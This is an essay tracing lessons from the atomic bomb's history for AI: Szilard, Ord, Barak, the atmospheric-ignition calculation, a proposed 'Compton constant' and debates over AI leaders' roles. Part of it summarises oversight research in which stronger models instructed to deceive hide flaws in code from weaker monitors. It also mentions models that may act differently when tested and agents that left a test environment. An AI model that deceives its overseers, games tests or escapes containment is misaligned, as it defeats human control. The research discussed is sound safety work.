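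Szilard had more success in persuading American physicists not to publish. That effort largely ended when Frédéric Joliot-Curie, a physicist in Paris, declined to withhold a paper on the neutrons that fission releases. According to MIRI's summary, his paper caused several world powers to start weapons programs. Grace judged that Szilard's secrecy probably slowed the German project "in expectation", meaning it was a reasonable bet given what he knew at the time. It may have made little difference, because the Germans fell far behind for unrelated reasons. She also concluded that the letter to Roosevelt led to a committee, but that the committee does not appear to have caused the later acceleration.

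The philosopher Toby Ord reached a similar verdict in *Lessons from the Development of the Atomic Bomb* (2022). He wrote that the atomic scientists had significant foresight and some notable successes, "but not obviously creating good effects overall". He thanks Grace for her help and cites her study, so his agreement is not independent confirmation. He does add evidence about Szilard's patent. Szilard learned that he could keep it secret only by assigning it to a British government office, and gave it to the Admiralty in 1936. Szilard later wrote that he had not wanted it to become public because he had read H. G. Wells.

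The book he meant was *The World Set Free*, a 1913 novel in which atomic weapons give attackers such an advantage that humanity has to form a world government. Szilard read it in 1932, a year before he thought of the chain reaction. He later said it did not send him into nuclear physics, but Ord thinks it must have guided him once events began to resemble its plot.

Ord's list of the people who most affected the bomb's development credits Szilard with the largest role in getting the American government involved. Ord's narrative is less flattering, since the program Szilard helped start spent its first years under a badly run committee with few resources. The two accounts are compatible if "involved" means only that the government began paying attention. An AI researcher who hopes to copy Szilard could likewise get a warning to the president and still find that other people make the important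 decisions.

### What Ord learned from five bomb programs

Ord writes for people who might develop other world-changing technologies, and AI is one of his main examples. He treats the Second World War as something like a natural experiment, since the United States, Britain, Germany, Japan and the Soviet Union all tried to develop the bomb under different conditions. He cautions that this evidence is limited, because new technologies such as AI are not in themselves weapons and may come from companies rather than governments at war. He compares the history to a report from a traveler who has visited a nearby country, which can warn of dangers but can't serve as a map.

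Rhodes warns most strongly about spies. By September 1941 the Soviet Union had a summary of the British research, possibly before American scientists had seen it, and one Soviet estimate put the atomic documents its spies collected at 10,000 typed pages in total. The Soviets also learned from official publications. The American government published a report on the project three days after the bombing of Nagasaki, then removed a sentence about reactor poisoning, which can shut a reactor down. Soviet readers compared the two editions line by line and noticed the deletion, which pointed them to the problem.

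Ord estimates that key ideas leaked from the American and British programs within two months to two years. He infers that an AI developer cannot count on building very powerful systems first and then using its lead to make them safe, because its rivals would be close behind even if its security were as good as that of Los Alamos. Safety research would therefore have to proceed alongside development. He raises the main objection himself, that only the Soviets spied so well and that they had help from communist sympathizers in other countries.

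The inference has another gap, because stolen ideas alone did not give the Soviet Union a bomb. It still needed uranium, reactors and factories, and it tested its first weapon four years after the Americans. Spying saved it perhaps one or two years. This gap is smaller for AI, which helps Ord's case. A thief who copied a finished AI model would have much less left to build, but would still need computers to run it.

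Ord also emphasizes how much depended on individuals. The British finished their report on the bomb's feasibility in July 1941 and sent it to Lyman Briggs, who headed the American committee. Briggs filed it without showing it to his scientists. Mark Oliphant, an Australian physicist in the British program, flew to the United States to find out why nobody had replied, and told Ernest Lawrence what the British had discovered. They then pressed the case in Washington. Over the next three years the American government spent more than a hundred times as much on the bomb as it had in the previous three. Szilard later said that Congress ought to create a medal for "meddling foreigners" and give the first one to Oliphant.

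Ord concedes that his list of influential people is subjective and favors those whose actions are easy to see. It also leans toward people who turned out to matter, so a concerned researcher today can't use it to estimate the chance of having a similar effect.

Ord thinks American leaders made a large mistake by keeping scientists out of policy. After Roosevelt set up a high-level committee on atomic policy, Vannevar Bush told the scientists not to consider or suggest policy ideas. Ord would have preferred the government to ask for their advice while making clear that it need not follow it. His account of 1945 is less reliable than the rest. He writes that Szilard's petition failed because it went through Byrnes, and that Groves fired many of the signers. But the archives show that Groves held on to the petition, and the historian Peter Kirstein found no evidence of a purge. Ord also writes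 that Niels Bohr convinced Roosevelt to share atomic knowledge with the Soviets and that Churchill blocked the plan, but Roosevelt signed the note rejecting it too.

A smaller lesson is that people can use the word "conservative" to mean opposite things. In 1939 Enrico Fermi thought the conservative course was to play down the chance of a chain reaction, while Szilard thought it was to assume that the reaction would work and take precautions. Ord saw the same confusion at a 2015 conference on AI safety in Puerto Rico. AI researchers thought it "conservative" to assume that progress would not be faster than expected, while safety specialists thought it "conservative" to assume that it would be faster.

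### Whether the bomb was inevitable

Boaz Barak, a Harvard computer scientist, read Rhodes on vacation in 2023 and could not remember a book that combined popular science and history so well. Ord emphasizes individuals, but Barak concludes in *Reflections on “Making the Atomic Bomb”*, on Windows on Theory, that the bomb "truly was inevitable", because physicists in Germany, France, Russia, Japan, Britain and the United States all realized it might be possible soon after Otto Hahn and Fritz Strassmann discovered fission.

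The Manhattan Project cost so much, he argues, because it tried to build a bomb as soon as anyone could. When managers had several possible methods, they paid for all of them at once, choosing speed over savings. When copper ran short, the Treasury lent 15,000 tons of silver for the electromagnetic plant. After the war, many countries could develop a bomb, or come close, for much less. Barak generalizes from this that the cost of an advance falls exponentially over time, so the advance goes from impossible to inevitable.

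He applies the idea to AI, where he expects more efficient training methods to make powerful systems cheaper. He therefore doubts that a pause would make much difference in the long run. A pause might even lead several companies or countries to reach the same capability at once. He suggests that without the Manhattan Project, the bomb would have arrived a few years later, probably in several countries at about the same time. He finds it hard to predict whether that would have been better or worse.

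Ord's evidence does not refute this, but it shows why a few years can matter. He thinks it very unlikely that the United States could have produced a bomb during the war without British help. If Oliphant had stayed at home and the project had run some months later, the war with Japan might have ended before the first bomb was ready, even if other countries had later built their own. Signatories of "Pacing the Frontier" could accept Barak's claim that nobody can prevent powerful AI and still want more time before it arrives. Barak also thinks that early decisions have lasting effects. He points out that only nine countries have nuclear weapons, that none has used them in war since Nagasaki, and that neither outcome was certain in 1945.

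He also lists two ways in which AI differs from the bomb. The bomb can only destroy, so a more powerful bomb is more dangerous, but a more capable AI system may be safer, as with a self-driving car. AI may also help defenders as much as attackers. Hackers can use it to find flaws in software, for example, but the software's makers can use it to find and repair the flaws first. He does not claim to know which side will benefit more.

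The two groups also differ in what they can predict. Several physicists estimated with pen and paper how much uranium-235 a bomb would need, and before anyone had made plutonium they could roughly predict how it would behave. AI researchers can forecast scores on particular tests a short way ahead, but they cannot confidently predict what those scores will mean for the world.

Ord's figures for the British report of 1941 support Barak on the physics but not on the cost:

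| | Estimate, July 1941 | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Uranium-235 per bomb | 10 kg | 64 kg of uranium, 80 percent of it uranium-235, though less would have worked |
| Explosive yield | 3.6 kilotons | About 13 kilotons |
| Cost of the plant | $20 million | More than 40 times as much |
| Operating cost per bomb | $1.4 million | About 70 times as much |

The physicists could calculate how a known material would behave, but they had much less to go on when estimating what it would take to build an industry that had never existed. Barak complained that writers on AI sometimes replaced real analysis with opinion polls and dubious calculations that put a percentage on some outcome, and called the result "cargo cult science". Two years later Max Tegmark, an MIT physicist and co-founder of the Future of Life Institute, asked AI companies to produce such a percentage, citing the Manhattan Project as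 precedent.

### Whether a bomb could ignite the atmosphere

The precedent dates from the summer of 1942, when Oppenheimer and Edward Teller led a group studying whether an atomic explosion could set off a larger one in deuterium, a heavy form of hydrogen. This idea became the hydrogen bomb. Teller noticed that either weapon would create heat without precedent on Earth, which might make nitrogen nuclei in the air or hydrogen nuclei in the sea fuse and release more heat. The reaction might then spread around the world. If he was right, a single secret test, German or American, could kill everyone.

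Oppenheimer told his superior, Arthur Compton, about Teller's concern that an atomic bomb might ignite the atmosphere. Compton recalled, in a passage Ord quotes from Rhodes, thinking it better to accept slavery under the Nazis than to "run a chance of drawing the final curtain on mankind". Hans Bethe and others immediately did the calculations and convinced Teller that the reaction could not sustain itself. It had looked possible only because Teller's initial assumptions greatly exaggerated the danger.

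A fusion reaction spreads through air only if each heated region gains energy from fusion faster than it loses energy, much of it as radiation. Physicists could estimate both rates because they already knew how much energy fusing nuclei release and how hot gas radiates. Where they lacked a measurement, they could use the most dangerous physically plausible value and check whether the reaction still died out. If it did, they didn't need to know the true value. Engineers do something similar when they check that a bridge would hold several times its heaviest load.

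Shortly before the Trinity test in 1945, Fermi jokingly offered to take bets on whether the bomb would ignite the atmosphere and, if so, whether it would destroy only New Mexico or the whole world. The Economist's *What are the chances of an AI apocalypse?* adds that the test was less reckless than the bet suggests, because Bethe had found such a disaster almost certainly impossible.

A calculation of this kind gives a margin of safety but does not by itself give a probability. Yet people now include a precise probability when they tell the story about Compton, and they disagree about what it was. *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight* (Engels, Baek and colleagues, 2025), a paper that Tegmark co-wrote, puts the estimate below 3 × 10⁻⁵, or about one in 33,000. dev.ua, a Ukrainian technology site summarizing a Guardian article, gave slightly less than one in three million, about 90 times smaller.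 The version historians usually trace comes from an interview with the novelist Pearl Buck, published in 1959, according to which Compton would have stopped the work if the chance had exceeded about three in a million. That figure lies between the other two, and both look like garbled copies of it.

In Buck's version, Compton would accept a risk of at most three in a million, and the calculated risk was slightly lower. This is hard to reconcile with his other recollection, in which he would not run any chance, or with Bethe's finding that ignition was practically impossible. Engels and colleagues call the story "apocryphal". They are probably right to doubt the number, but physicists did worry about ignition and calculate the risk.

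Ord thinks the calculation deserved more scrutiny than it got. Wartime secrecy kept outsiders from reviewing it, and the scientists who did it wanted the bomb to work. He would have assigned some physicists to argue as strongly as they could against going ahead, and had another team work on the problem independently. He also questions whether a few scientists in one country had the right to decide for everyone that the check was good enough.

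Ord's best evidence that able physicists can make serious errors is the Castle Bravo test of 1954. The bomb's fuel contained two isotopes of lithium, and the Los Alamos scientists assumed that lithium-7 would contribute nothing. It contributed more energy than the lithium-6, and the bomb yielded 15 megatons instead of the predicted five. Ord argues that before a test that might end the world, the chance of a major mistake in the calculation should be below 1 percent, and he doubts that it was. By his argument, Compton's figure of three in a million hardly matters, because a 1 percent chance that the reasoning was badly wrong would be more than 3,000 times larger.

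The Castle Bravo scientists were predicting a yield in 1954, while Bethe and his colleagues only had to show that energy losses would exceed gains by a wide margin, so the comparison is inexact. But if Bethe's group had missed an important reaction in 1942, their margin could have been wrong too.

German physicists apparently had a similar worry. Albert Speer, the armaments minister, recalled that he asked Werner Heisenberg whether a uranium chain reaction would certainly stay under control and got no final answer.

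### A "Compton constant" for AI

In May 2025 The Guardian's *AI firms warned to calculate threat of super intelligence* reported Tegmark's proposal that, before releasing all-powerful systems, companies repeat the safety calculations that preceded the Trinity test. He had calculated a 90 percent probability that a highly advanced AI would pose an existential threat. A few weeks earlier, Engels and colleagues had introduced the term "Compton constant" for the probability that humans will lose control of an artificial superintelligence, an AI far more capable than people. The Russian-language report *Компании должны просчитать риск потери контроля над искусственным интеллектом*, from sud.ua, mistakenly dates the term to 1945.

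Tegmark wanted a number partly for political reasons. He argued that it is not enough for a company to feel that it has things under control, and that if several companies calculated the risk and published the results, governments might find the will to agree on common safety rules. Publication would also improve on the work of 1942, which a few people did in secret, by giving outsiders a chance to find mistakes. Ord thought the wartime physicists lacked that kind of check.

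Engels and colleagues started from the safety standards of other industries. The United States requires fewer than one fatality per 100,000 hours of flight, and a less than one in 10,000 chance per year that a nuclear reactor's core will suffer damage. AI has no equivalent standard. Experts' guesses at the Compton constant range from negligibly small (LeCun) to high enough that loss of control would be the default outcome (Hinton), with Amodei's at 10 to 20 percent.

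For the paper, researchers had language models play games in which a weaker model tries to catch a stronger one cheating, for example by finding a flaw that the stronger model has hidden in a computer program. With a fixed gap in strength between the two models, the estimated chance that oversight would succeed ranged from 9.4 percent to 51.7 percent, depending on the game. The highest figure is little better than chance, because a judge guessing at random in that game would have been right half the time. The worst results imply a failure rate of about 90 percent, the same as Tegmark's figure for real superintelligence. But the games were simple, and the researchers had instructed the models to deceive. They do not claim to have estimated the constant, and propose that a later version with more realistic tests could do so.

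They also show why the constant alone is not enough. Suppose that companies put AI systems under the supervision of weaker ones again and again, at intervals of τ, and that a single failure means permanent loss of control. If each attempt fails with probability *p*, the probability of still being in control after time *t* is

(1 − *p*)^(*t*/τ)

and the time after which that probability falls to one half is

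τ × log(½) / log(1 − *p*).

With a new attempt every six months, the half-life would be about 34 years at a failure rate of 1 percent and just over three years at 10 percent. A company could therefore publish a risk that sounded tolerable for each new system even as the total risk became high. Making fewer attempts would lower the total risk even if each attempt were no safer. The formula assumes that the attempts are independent and equally risky, which may not be true if each generation is more capable than the last.

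An AI version of the 1942 calculation would need three things that nobody has. The first is a precise definition of the event. OpenAI's agents left their test environment in July 2026, for example, but that is far short of the permanent loss of control in the formula. The second is a theory that connects how a system is trained to what it will do in new situations. A commenter on Barak's post compared the state of AI to discovering fission before Newton or Galileo. The third is a worst case to calculate from. Physics limits how much energy nitrogen can release, but no known law limits what a very capable AI system might try.

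Testing is harder for AI as well. Nitrogen behaves the same way whether or not it is being tested, but a capable model might recognize a test and act differently. Engineers can count accidents to estimate the risk of aircraft, but that won't work for AI if the first serious accident might leave no chance to learn from it. Estimates for nuclear reactors may be a better guide, since engineers can calculate them from the failure rates of separate parts. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025), which Tegmark helped to prepare with Yoshua Bengio and researchers from OpenAI and Google DeepMind, similarly suggests combining several methods of control and trying to quantify the chance that they succeed together. It lists this as a goal for future research, so the tools that Tegmark wanted companies to use did not yet exist when he asked.

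Barak's complaint about false precision therefore applies to the 90 percent figure, though less to the paper, which at least measures something and states how simple its games are. Tegmark could reply that people are making the decision anyway, and that a published number exposes the reasoning behind it. That reply holds only if outsiders can check the calculation. The companies would have the same motive as the wartime physicists to find that the danger was small, and there is so little theory to constrain them that they could get almost any answer by choosing their assumptions.

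### Rhodes's view of AI

Rhodes, who is 89 and has never met Amodei, is less alarmed than many of his readers. He told Cory Weinberg of The Information that the first thing that struck him about AI was the "moral panic", the general feeling that a new technology will destroy the world, which he has seen throughout the history he studies. He said preachers in seventeenth-century Britain called coal the devil's excrement when people began burning it, and that people also protested against the first cars. He thinks every technology has a dark side and a bright side, and that "we slowly surround it with social, legal, moral, cultural controls" until it becomes an ordinary human artifact.

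He offered the Anthropic book club a similar perspective. Weinberg thought Amodei and his employees might disagree, since Amodei has put the chance of AI going very badly for civilization at 25 percent and many of them believe they are living through a unique moment in history. Rhodes is now writing a comic novel about robots who take over a world where only children remain. He said the robots are stupid and the children are bright.

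The record of false alarms is a good reason to be skeptical of any new one, and Rhodes knows that record better than most of the people he was addressing. Nuclear weapons partly fit his pattern, since governments developed treaties and habits of restraint around them. But coal is an awkward example, because the carbon dioxide it releases is now among the dangers the Bulletin's board weighs when it sets the Doomsday Clock. The sample is also biased, since historians can only look back on technologies that people survived. The same commenter on Barak's post argued that peace between nuclear powers had depended two or three times on one person's sensible choice, and that the world might be less lucky next time.

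Rhodes's pattern also depends on having time to correct mistakes. The first treaty limiting nuclear tests came in 1963, eighteen years after Hiroshima, and by then both superpowers had hydrogen bombs. AI researchers who fear a permanent loss of control doubt that they would have that long to put controls in place. Rhodes's examples can't settle that disagreement, because people could keep regulating coal and cars long after the first accidents.

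## Oppenheimer, Szilard and Rotblat as roles for AI researchers

Rhodes's book describes many physicists, and people who compare AI with the bomb usually settle on one of them. J. Robert Oppenheimer directed the laboratory that designed the weapon and afterwards tried to limit nuclear arms. Leo Szilard urged the American government to start the work and later tried to restrain it. Joseph Rotblat, a Polish physicist, left Los Alamos while his colleagues were still building the bomb. An AI researcher who takes Oppenheimer as a model can build first and worry afterwards, one who prefers Szilard can keep building while asking for rules, and one who follows Rotblat has to quit.

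### Where the phrase "Oppenheimer moment" comes from

At a panel after a New York preview of *Oppenheimer*, shortly before the film opened on 21 July 2023, the television journalist Chuck Todd asked its director, Christopher Nolan, whether people would keep re-examining the physicist. Nolan said he hoped so, and that the leading AI researchers he talked to "literally refer to this – right now – as their Oppenheimer moment" (Geraghty, *Christopher Nolan warns that AI is reaching an ‘Oppenheimer moment’*). He added that they were looking to history to learn what responsibilities scientists have when their inventions may have unintended consequences.

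Rolling Stone UK's headline presented the phrase as Nolan's own warning. His warnings on the panel were more specific. He complained that companies talked about algorithms to avoid responsibility for what the algorithms did, and he feared that AI would eventually run defense systems, including nuclear weapons. He said "we're doomed" if people treated an AI system as separate from whoever programmed and used it. Hollywood's writers were on strike, its actors were joining them, and AI was one of the issues in dispute, so he was also thinking of his own industry.

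Nolan did not name any of the researchers. They may have used those exact words, or he may have been summarizing several conversations. People who talk to a director about his new film are also likely to borrow its title. His remark is the best-known evidence that AI researchers used the phrase before the film came out, but it is secondhand.

Sam Altman recommended a biography of Oppenheimer in 2015, and Geoffrey Hinton was paraphrasing Oppenheimer well before he left Google in the spring of 2023. Nolan's claim is therefore plausible, and his film probably gave a name to a comparison some people in AI were already making.

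Writers have since applied the phrase to very different events. Nautilus used it for Jacob Coxon's resignation from Anthropic, and *AI's Oppenheimer Moment* (Torenberg, 2026) used it for the same company's dispute with the Department of War. Coxon refused to go on building AI, whereas Anthropic was willing to build it but refused two ways of using it, so readers can infer little from the phrase except that somebody feels responsible.

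Nolan's explanation of the phrase doesn't fit the history well either. The destruction of Hiroshima was the intended consequence of the Manhattan Project. The arms race was closer to an unintended consequence, but James Franck and his colleagues predicted it in writing two months before the attack.

Mecklin (2023) interviewed Nolan for the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists in May 2023. Nolan said he didn't make films to send a message, and called Oppenheimer "the ultimate Rorschach test". He built the character by comparing what Oppenheimer said with what he did and looking for differences. The same comparison is sensible for AI researchers who claim one of the physicists' roles.

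### Oppenheimer, who built the bomb and then argued about it

In June 1945 Oppenheimer signed the Scientific Panel's advice to use the bomb, and in July he kept Szilard's petition from circulating at Los Alamos. After the war he told President Truman that he felt he had blood on his hands, which became his best-known expression of guilt. He supported international control of atomic energy and, according to Mecklin, became the first chair of the Bulletin's Board of Sponsors. He also opposed developing the hydrogen bomb.

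In 1953 a former congressional aide told the FBI that Oppenheimer was a Soviet spy, and President Eisenhower ordered officials to cut him off from secret information. After 19 days of hearings, a government panel refused to restore his clearance. The Energy Department vacated that decision in December 2022 because the process had been unfair. Mecklin thinks the government, which had honored Oppenheimer for building the atomic bomb, really denied him clearance because he opposed the hydrogen bomb.

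On a visit to Japan in 1960, Oppenheimer said that he did not regret his part in the bomb's technical success. He seems to have regretted what governments did with it, and perhaps how little he had done to influence them, more than the work itself, so "builds and regrets" is too simple a description of him.

Hinton borrowed the words from Oppenheimer's testimony at the 1954 hearings. Oppenheimer was explaining why he had dropped his objections to the hydrogen bomb after physicists found a much better design in 1951. He said that when you see something that is "technically sweet", you go ahead and do it, and you argue about what to do with it only after you have had your technical success. He said it had been that way with the atomic bomb.

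Hinton used to paraphrase the beginning of this remark when people asked how he could work on something potentially dangerous. By May 2023 he had stopped. The part about arguing afterwards matters more, because it depends on there being time to argue. In 1945 there was very little. Hiroshima was bombed three weeks after the Trinity test, and the Interim Committee had recommended the attack six weeks before the test.

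For much of his career, Hinton had a better excuse than Oppenheimer for putting off the debate, since neural networks worked poorly for decades and there was little to argue about. The excuse weakens as the systems improve. A researcher who believes that a future AI system could escape control within months of its creation can't reasonably wait until it exists to discuss the matter.

### Altman, from Oppenheimer to Prometheus

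The biography Altman recommended was *American Prometheus*, by Kai Bird and Martin Sherwin, on which Nolan based his film. Znews' *Điểm tương đồng giữa Sam Altman và ‘cha đẻ’ của bom nguyên tử*, a Vietnamese article by a writer who interviewed Altman, says that Altman chose the book when a New York Times editor asked him for a favorite. It now has a prominent place in the library at OpenAI's headquarters, according to the article. When the writer asked whether Oppenheimer was his hero, Altman only smiled. He admitted that he and Oppenheimer share a birthday but said other people had noticed it.

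In an email to Elon Musk from OpenAI's earliest days, since made public in court filings, Altman raised the idea of a "Manhattan Project" for AI. He reasoned that nobody could stop people from developing AI, so somebody other than Google should do it first. This is much closer to Szilard's reasoning about Germany in 1939 than to anything in Oppenheimer's later speeches.

His other atomic references are about speed and scale. He keeps a rod of depleted uranium on his desk, and demonstrated it with a Geiger counter to the reporter for Forbes India's *Sam Altman*. He told the magazine that people theorized they could unlock the energy in uranium and a couple of decades later had an atomic bomb, which he called "just a crazy, fast thing." It actually took less time. The Trinity test came twelve years after Szilard's idea and only six and a half years after the discovery of fission.

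Journalists have compared Altman with Oppenheimer more forcefully than he has himself. New York Magazine published *Sam Altman Is the Oppenheimer of Our Age* (2023) two months after the film *Oppenheimer* opened. Ronan Farrow and Andrew Marantz of The New Yorker compared the two men in a long investigation of whether people could trust Altman, and they answered questions about the comparison on WNYC Studios' *Sam Altman’s Trust Issues at OpenAI*.

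Forbes India instead puts him in the line of Thomas Edison and Steve Jobs, who pushed technology into daily life, and calls him an investor and an accelerator more than an engineer or scientist. If that is right, his nearest counterpart on the Manhattan Project is Leslie Groves, who found the money, built the factories and hired Oppenheimer. Hardly anyone in AI compares themselves with Groves, although the labs need people who do his job.

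In October 2026 Altman accepted a different comparison. Vanity Fair asked how he would like the history of AI to remember him. Spider's Web's *Szef OpenAI mówi o sobie jak o zbawcy ludzkości* (2026), a Polish account of the interview, reports that he preferred not to think about it and called dwelling on one's own importance a toxic way to live. But he added that he wanted AI to be something people were given, like fire or electricity, not something that happened to them.

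The interviewer suggested Prometheus, who stole fire from the gods in Greek myth. Yildirim (2026), in *Sam Altman Thinks He's the Prometheus of Silicon Valley*, quotes Altman's answer as "closer to that than other things you could come up with for sure". In Spider's Web's account, he only repeats the name. The interviewer said it first in both versions, so the English and Polish headlines exaggerate a little in presenting the idea as Altman's own.

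LiFO's *Από τον Oppenheimer στον Προμηθέα* (2026), a Greek report on the magazine's cover, uses its headline to describe the change as a move from Oppenheimer to Prometheus. The two figures were already linked, since Bird and Sherwin had put Prometheus in the title of their biography of Oppenheimer. They had in mind that Oppenheimer's own side punished him for what he brought it, whereas Altman's version includes only the gift.

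The Prometheus role justifies giving powerful AI to as many people as possible. Altman contrasts it with the view, which he says some people in technology held, that a few specialists should control the most advanced systems and decide what everyone else may have. He called such people "benevolent dictators". The atomic scientists offer no precedent for wide distribution, since those who wanted international control meant control by governments, and nobody proposed giving the bomb to the public. Anyone who compares AI to fire is treating it as a general tool whose benefits outweigh its accidents, and has largely abandoned the comparison with the bomb.

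Altman hasn't given it up completely. He told Vanity Fair that he feared both an accident in which AI escapes control and a few companies or people holding most of its power. He said OpenAI had held back its model GPT-6.1 Astra because it was too risky. He also supports open models, which anyone can download, though he expects them to cause a wave of attacks on computer systems. It may be defensible to hold back one model while welcoming others that nobody can recall, but the myth doesn't help in deciding how to strike that balance.

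### Szilard, who started the work and tried to restrain it

In June 2026 Emily Chang of Bloomberg talked with Dario Amodei about Oppenheimer for *Inside Anthropic, the $965 Billion AI Juggernaut* (2026). According to the summary published with the transcript, Amodei identified with Szilard rather than Oppenheimer and stressed the need for checks and balances.

It is easy to see why Szilard's role appeals to AI researchers. He saw the danger of nuclear weapons before officials did, and Rhodes writes that his deepest ambition, stronger even than his commitment to science, was somehow to save the world. The Information reports that Amodei and his sister Daniela, who co-founded Anthropic with him, grew up wanting "to save the world together". Szilard tried to keep fission research out of the journals, and Amodei wrote some of his early memos at OpenAI on computers with no internet connection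 so that nobody could steal the memos remotely.

The Information describes Szilard as the man who first conceived of the chain reaction and then campaigned to keep it under human control. This description omits the years between, which are the most relevant to the head of an AI company. In 1939 Szilard helped write a letter asking the president to support the research, and he then worked with Enrico Fermi on the first reactor. He had been working toward it for nearly four years when it ran in Chicago in December 1942. Szilard recalled that he shook Fermi's hand that day and said it would go down as a black day in the history of mankind.

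Szilard's example can therefore justify asking for restraint while building a technology that one believes to be very dangerous, if somebody worse would otherwise build it first. Amodei has done both. His company, Anthropic, trains some of the most capable models, and he signed "Pacing the Frontier", the July 2026 request for tools to slow AI down.

But Amodei has much more power than Szilard had. After the Army took over the project in 1942, Szilard could not stop, redirect or delay it. He could only write memoranda and collect signatures. Amodei runs his company and can decide what it trains and when it releases a model. When the Department of War wanted to use his models in ways he opposed, he refused. Someone in that position who thinks of himself as Szilard may look mainly to Washington for restraint and overlook the restraint he could exercise himself. Amodei could answer that a single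 company can't slow the whole field. That is true, and Szilard used the same reasoning to justify his letter.

### A race that Germany was not running

Szilard's letter was based on the belief that Germany might get the bomb first. German leaders decided against a full-scale program in June 1942. Albert Speer and the physicists thought a bomb would take three or four years, too long to affect the war, and Germany needed the materials and workers for other weapons. Speer's doubt about whether a chain reaction would stay under control may also have influenced the decision. The American Army began organizing its construction program that same summer, so the United States spent nearly all of its $2 billion after Germany's decision.

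Daniel Ellsberg, who leaked the Pentagon Papers in 1971, experienced a similar mistaken fear in the late 1950s, when he worked at RAND, a research organization that advised the Air Force. American intelligence expected the Soviet Union to have several hundred intercontinental missiles by 1960 or 1961, enough to destroy most American bombers on the ground in a surprise attack. Ellsberg and his colleagues worked desperately to prevent such an attack. According to a secret 1961 estimate, the Soviet Union had four of these missiles and the United States had about forty. In his book *The Doomsday Machine*, Ellsberg wrote that the missile gap was exactly as unfounded as the earlier fear of a German crash program.

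These cases suggest a serious objection to the Szilard role. If the rival is not racing, calling for a sprint only brings the dangerous technology forward. Without the fear of Hitler, the United States might have found it hard to justify a program that took 0.4 percent of its economic output in its peak year, and the bomb might have come years later. If it had arrived after Stalin's death in 1953, governments might have had a better chance of agreeing to control it. The Soviet Union also entered a race by mistake in the 1970s, when it built a vast biological weapons program partly because it assumed that the United States, which had already destroyed its own biological weapons, was cheating on the treaty that banned them.

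In 1939, Szilard and the other physicists could not have known that Germany was far from a bomb. German chemists had discovered fission, and Werner Heisenberg, a leading theorist, had stayed in Germany. Einstein's letter reported that Germany had stopped selling uranium from the Czech mines it had seized. Waiting for proof would have meant trusting Hitler's government to be slow. If Germany had been only two years from a bomb, the letter would now look very wise. Intelligence can also underestimate a rival. American officials expected the Soviet Union to take much longer to build a bomb than it did.

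I find that reply convincing for 1939 but weak for late 1944, when the Allies had evidence that Germany had no bomb.

 

By then the program had momentum and a new enemy, and almost nobody stopped working on it. In his July 1945 petition, Szilard acknowledged that Germany's defeat had removed the original danger, but he had stayed on the project until then. The scientists' false belief about their rival is easier to forgive than their failure to act once they learned it was false.

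Katja Grace found no sign that Szilard's letter led to the later acceleration of the American bomb program. If she is right, he deserves both less credit and less blame for it. An AI researcher who claims his role can't take credit for influencing events without also accepting responsibility.

The warning needs some adjustment for AI. Companies release their models, so they can measure how far ahead or behind their rivals they are, which Szilard could never do with Heisenberg. American labs are plainly competing. It is harder to establish whether a foreign government is making an all-out attempt to build AI far more capable than people, and this is the claim people would most likely use to justify a national sprint. Evidence could come from researchers who suddenly stop publishing, large purchases of computer chips or government budgets, but secrecy makes it harder to check. The estimate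 that disproved the missile gap was classified above top secret, and the public went on believing in the gap.

A race based on a mistake can also become real. The Americans set out to beat Germany and ended up racing the Soviet Union, whose scientists were building a bomb in earnest by 1945.

### Rotblat, who left

In the autumn of 1944 Rotblat learned from a British colleague that Germany had no bomb program to deter, and he resigned. According to Ellsberg, officials threatened to deport him if he revealed his reasons, because they feared others would follow him. Common Dreams' *No, We Don’t Need a New Manhattan Project for AI* calls him the only scientist to leave the project on ethical grounds. It quotes his later judgment that secrecy and one state's wish to dominate had corrupted nuclear science from the start, and that scientists "have a great deal to answer for".

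The essay presents Rotblat as an example for the age of AI, but the people who leave AI labs do not seem to treat him as one. Neither the 2024 letter on the right to warn nor the posts that Nautilus quoted about Coxon's resignation mention him or any other atomic scientist. Somebody who left a lab may well have cited Rotblat elsewhere, but his name has not become part of how they explain themselves in public, the way Szilard's has for Amodei.

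One likely reason is that he is much less famous. Another is that his case differs from theirs. Rotblat's stated purpose in joining was to deter a German bomb, and he left when that purpose disappeared. Coxon left while the labs were still racing, because he thought the race itself was dangerous. A closer parallel would be an employee who joined a lab to keep it ahead of a particular rival and quit after learning that the rival had stopped.

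Like Rotblat after he left the Manhattan Project, Hinton spent years warning the public after he left Google. But Rotblat left before the bomb existed, while Hinton left at 75, when chatbots built on his ideas already had millions of users.

In AI, leaving one lab often means starting or joining another. Amodei told Chang that he left OpenAI because he could not trust its leaders, and that the way to resolve such a disagreement was for each side to go off and do its own thing. He and six others founded Anthropic, which became one of OpenAI's strongest competitors. Rotblat had no such option, and his resignation left the bomb project with one fewer physicist. Anthropic's founders may still have been right to go, if a more careful competitor makes the others more careful too, but it would be odd to count their departure as an act of refusal when it added another company to the race.

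Rotblat's example is also the only one of the three that requires a researcher to give up influence over the work. People who stay can argue that a careful person should hold their job instead of a careless one. Rotblat's colleagues could have said the same, and their presence did not prevent the atomic bombing of Japan. It is hard to say whether more resignations would have prevented it, because Rotblat's was the only one.

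### Torenberg on who should decide

Erik Torenberg, of the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz (a16z), thinks the labs have misread Oppenheimer. He begins with the scene in Nolan's film in which Oppenheimer confesses his guilt to Truman. The president mocks him and tells him that the people of Hiroshima and Nagasaki care about who dropped the bomb, not who built it. Torenberg notes that the meeting happened and that Truman called Oppenheimer a crybaby in a later letter. He is interested in the scene because nobody in the film doubts that the government will decide how to use the weapon.

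He then imagines a 1945 in which a private company, the McBombalds Corporation, has invented the atomic bomb and Oppenheimer runs the company. Truman faces an invasion of Japan that could cause huge casualties and asks to buy the two available bombs. Oppenheimer replies that his board is uncomfortable with attacks on cities. He offers a demonstration in an uninhabited place, or a bomb with a switch that disarms it over populated areas. The company will keep its own bombs without the switch, and he assures the president that its managers are trustworthy.

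Torenberg criticizes Anthropic for refusing to accept the Department of War's terms. He argues that if Amodei is right that AI resembles a nuclear weapon, then a private citizen already holds such a weapon and is bargaining with an elected government over its use. He concedes that nuclear weapons may have been a mistake and that the American government will not always be the best steward. But he thinks anyone who objects to government control must explain why someone else deserves the power.

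The thought experiment is effective against a company that says it is building something as dangerous as the bomb but also claims the ordinary rights of a supplier. Torenberg is an investor whose firm has financial interests in how Washington treats technology companies, but his question is fair regardless.

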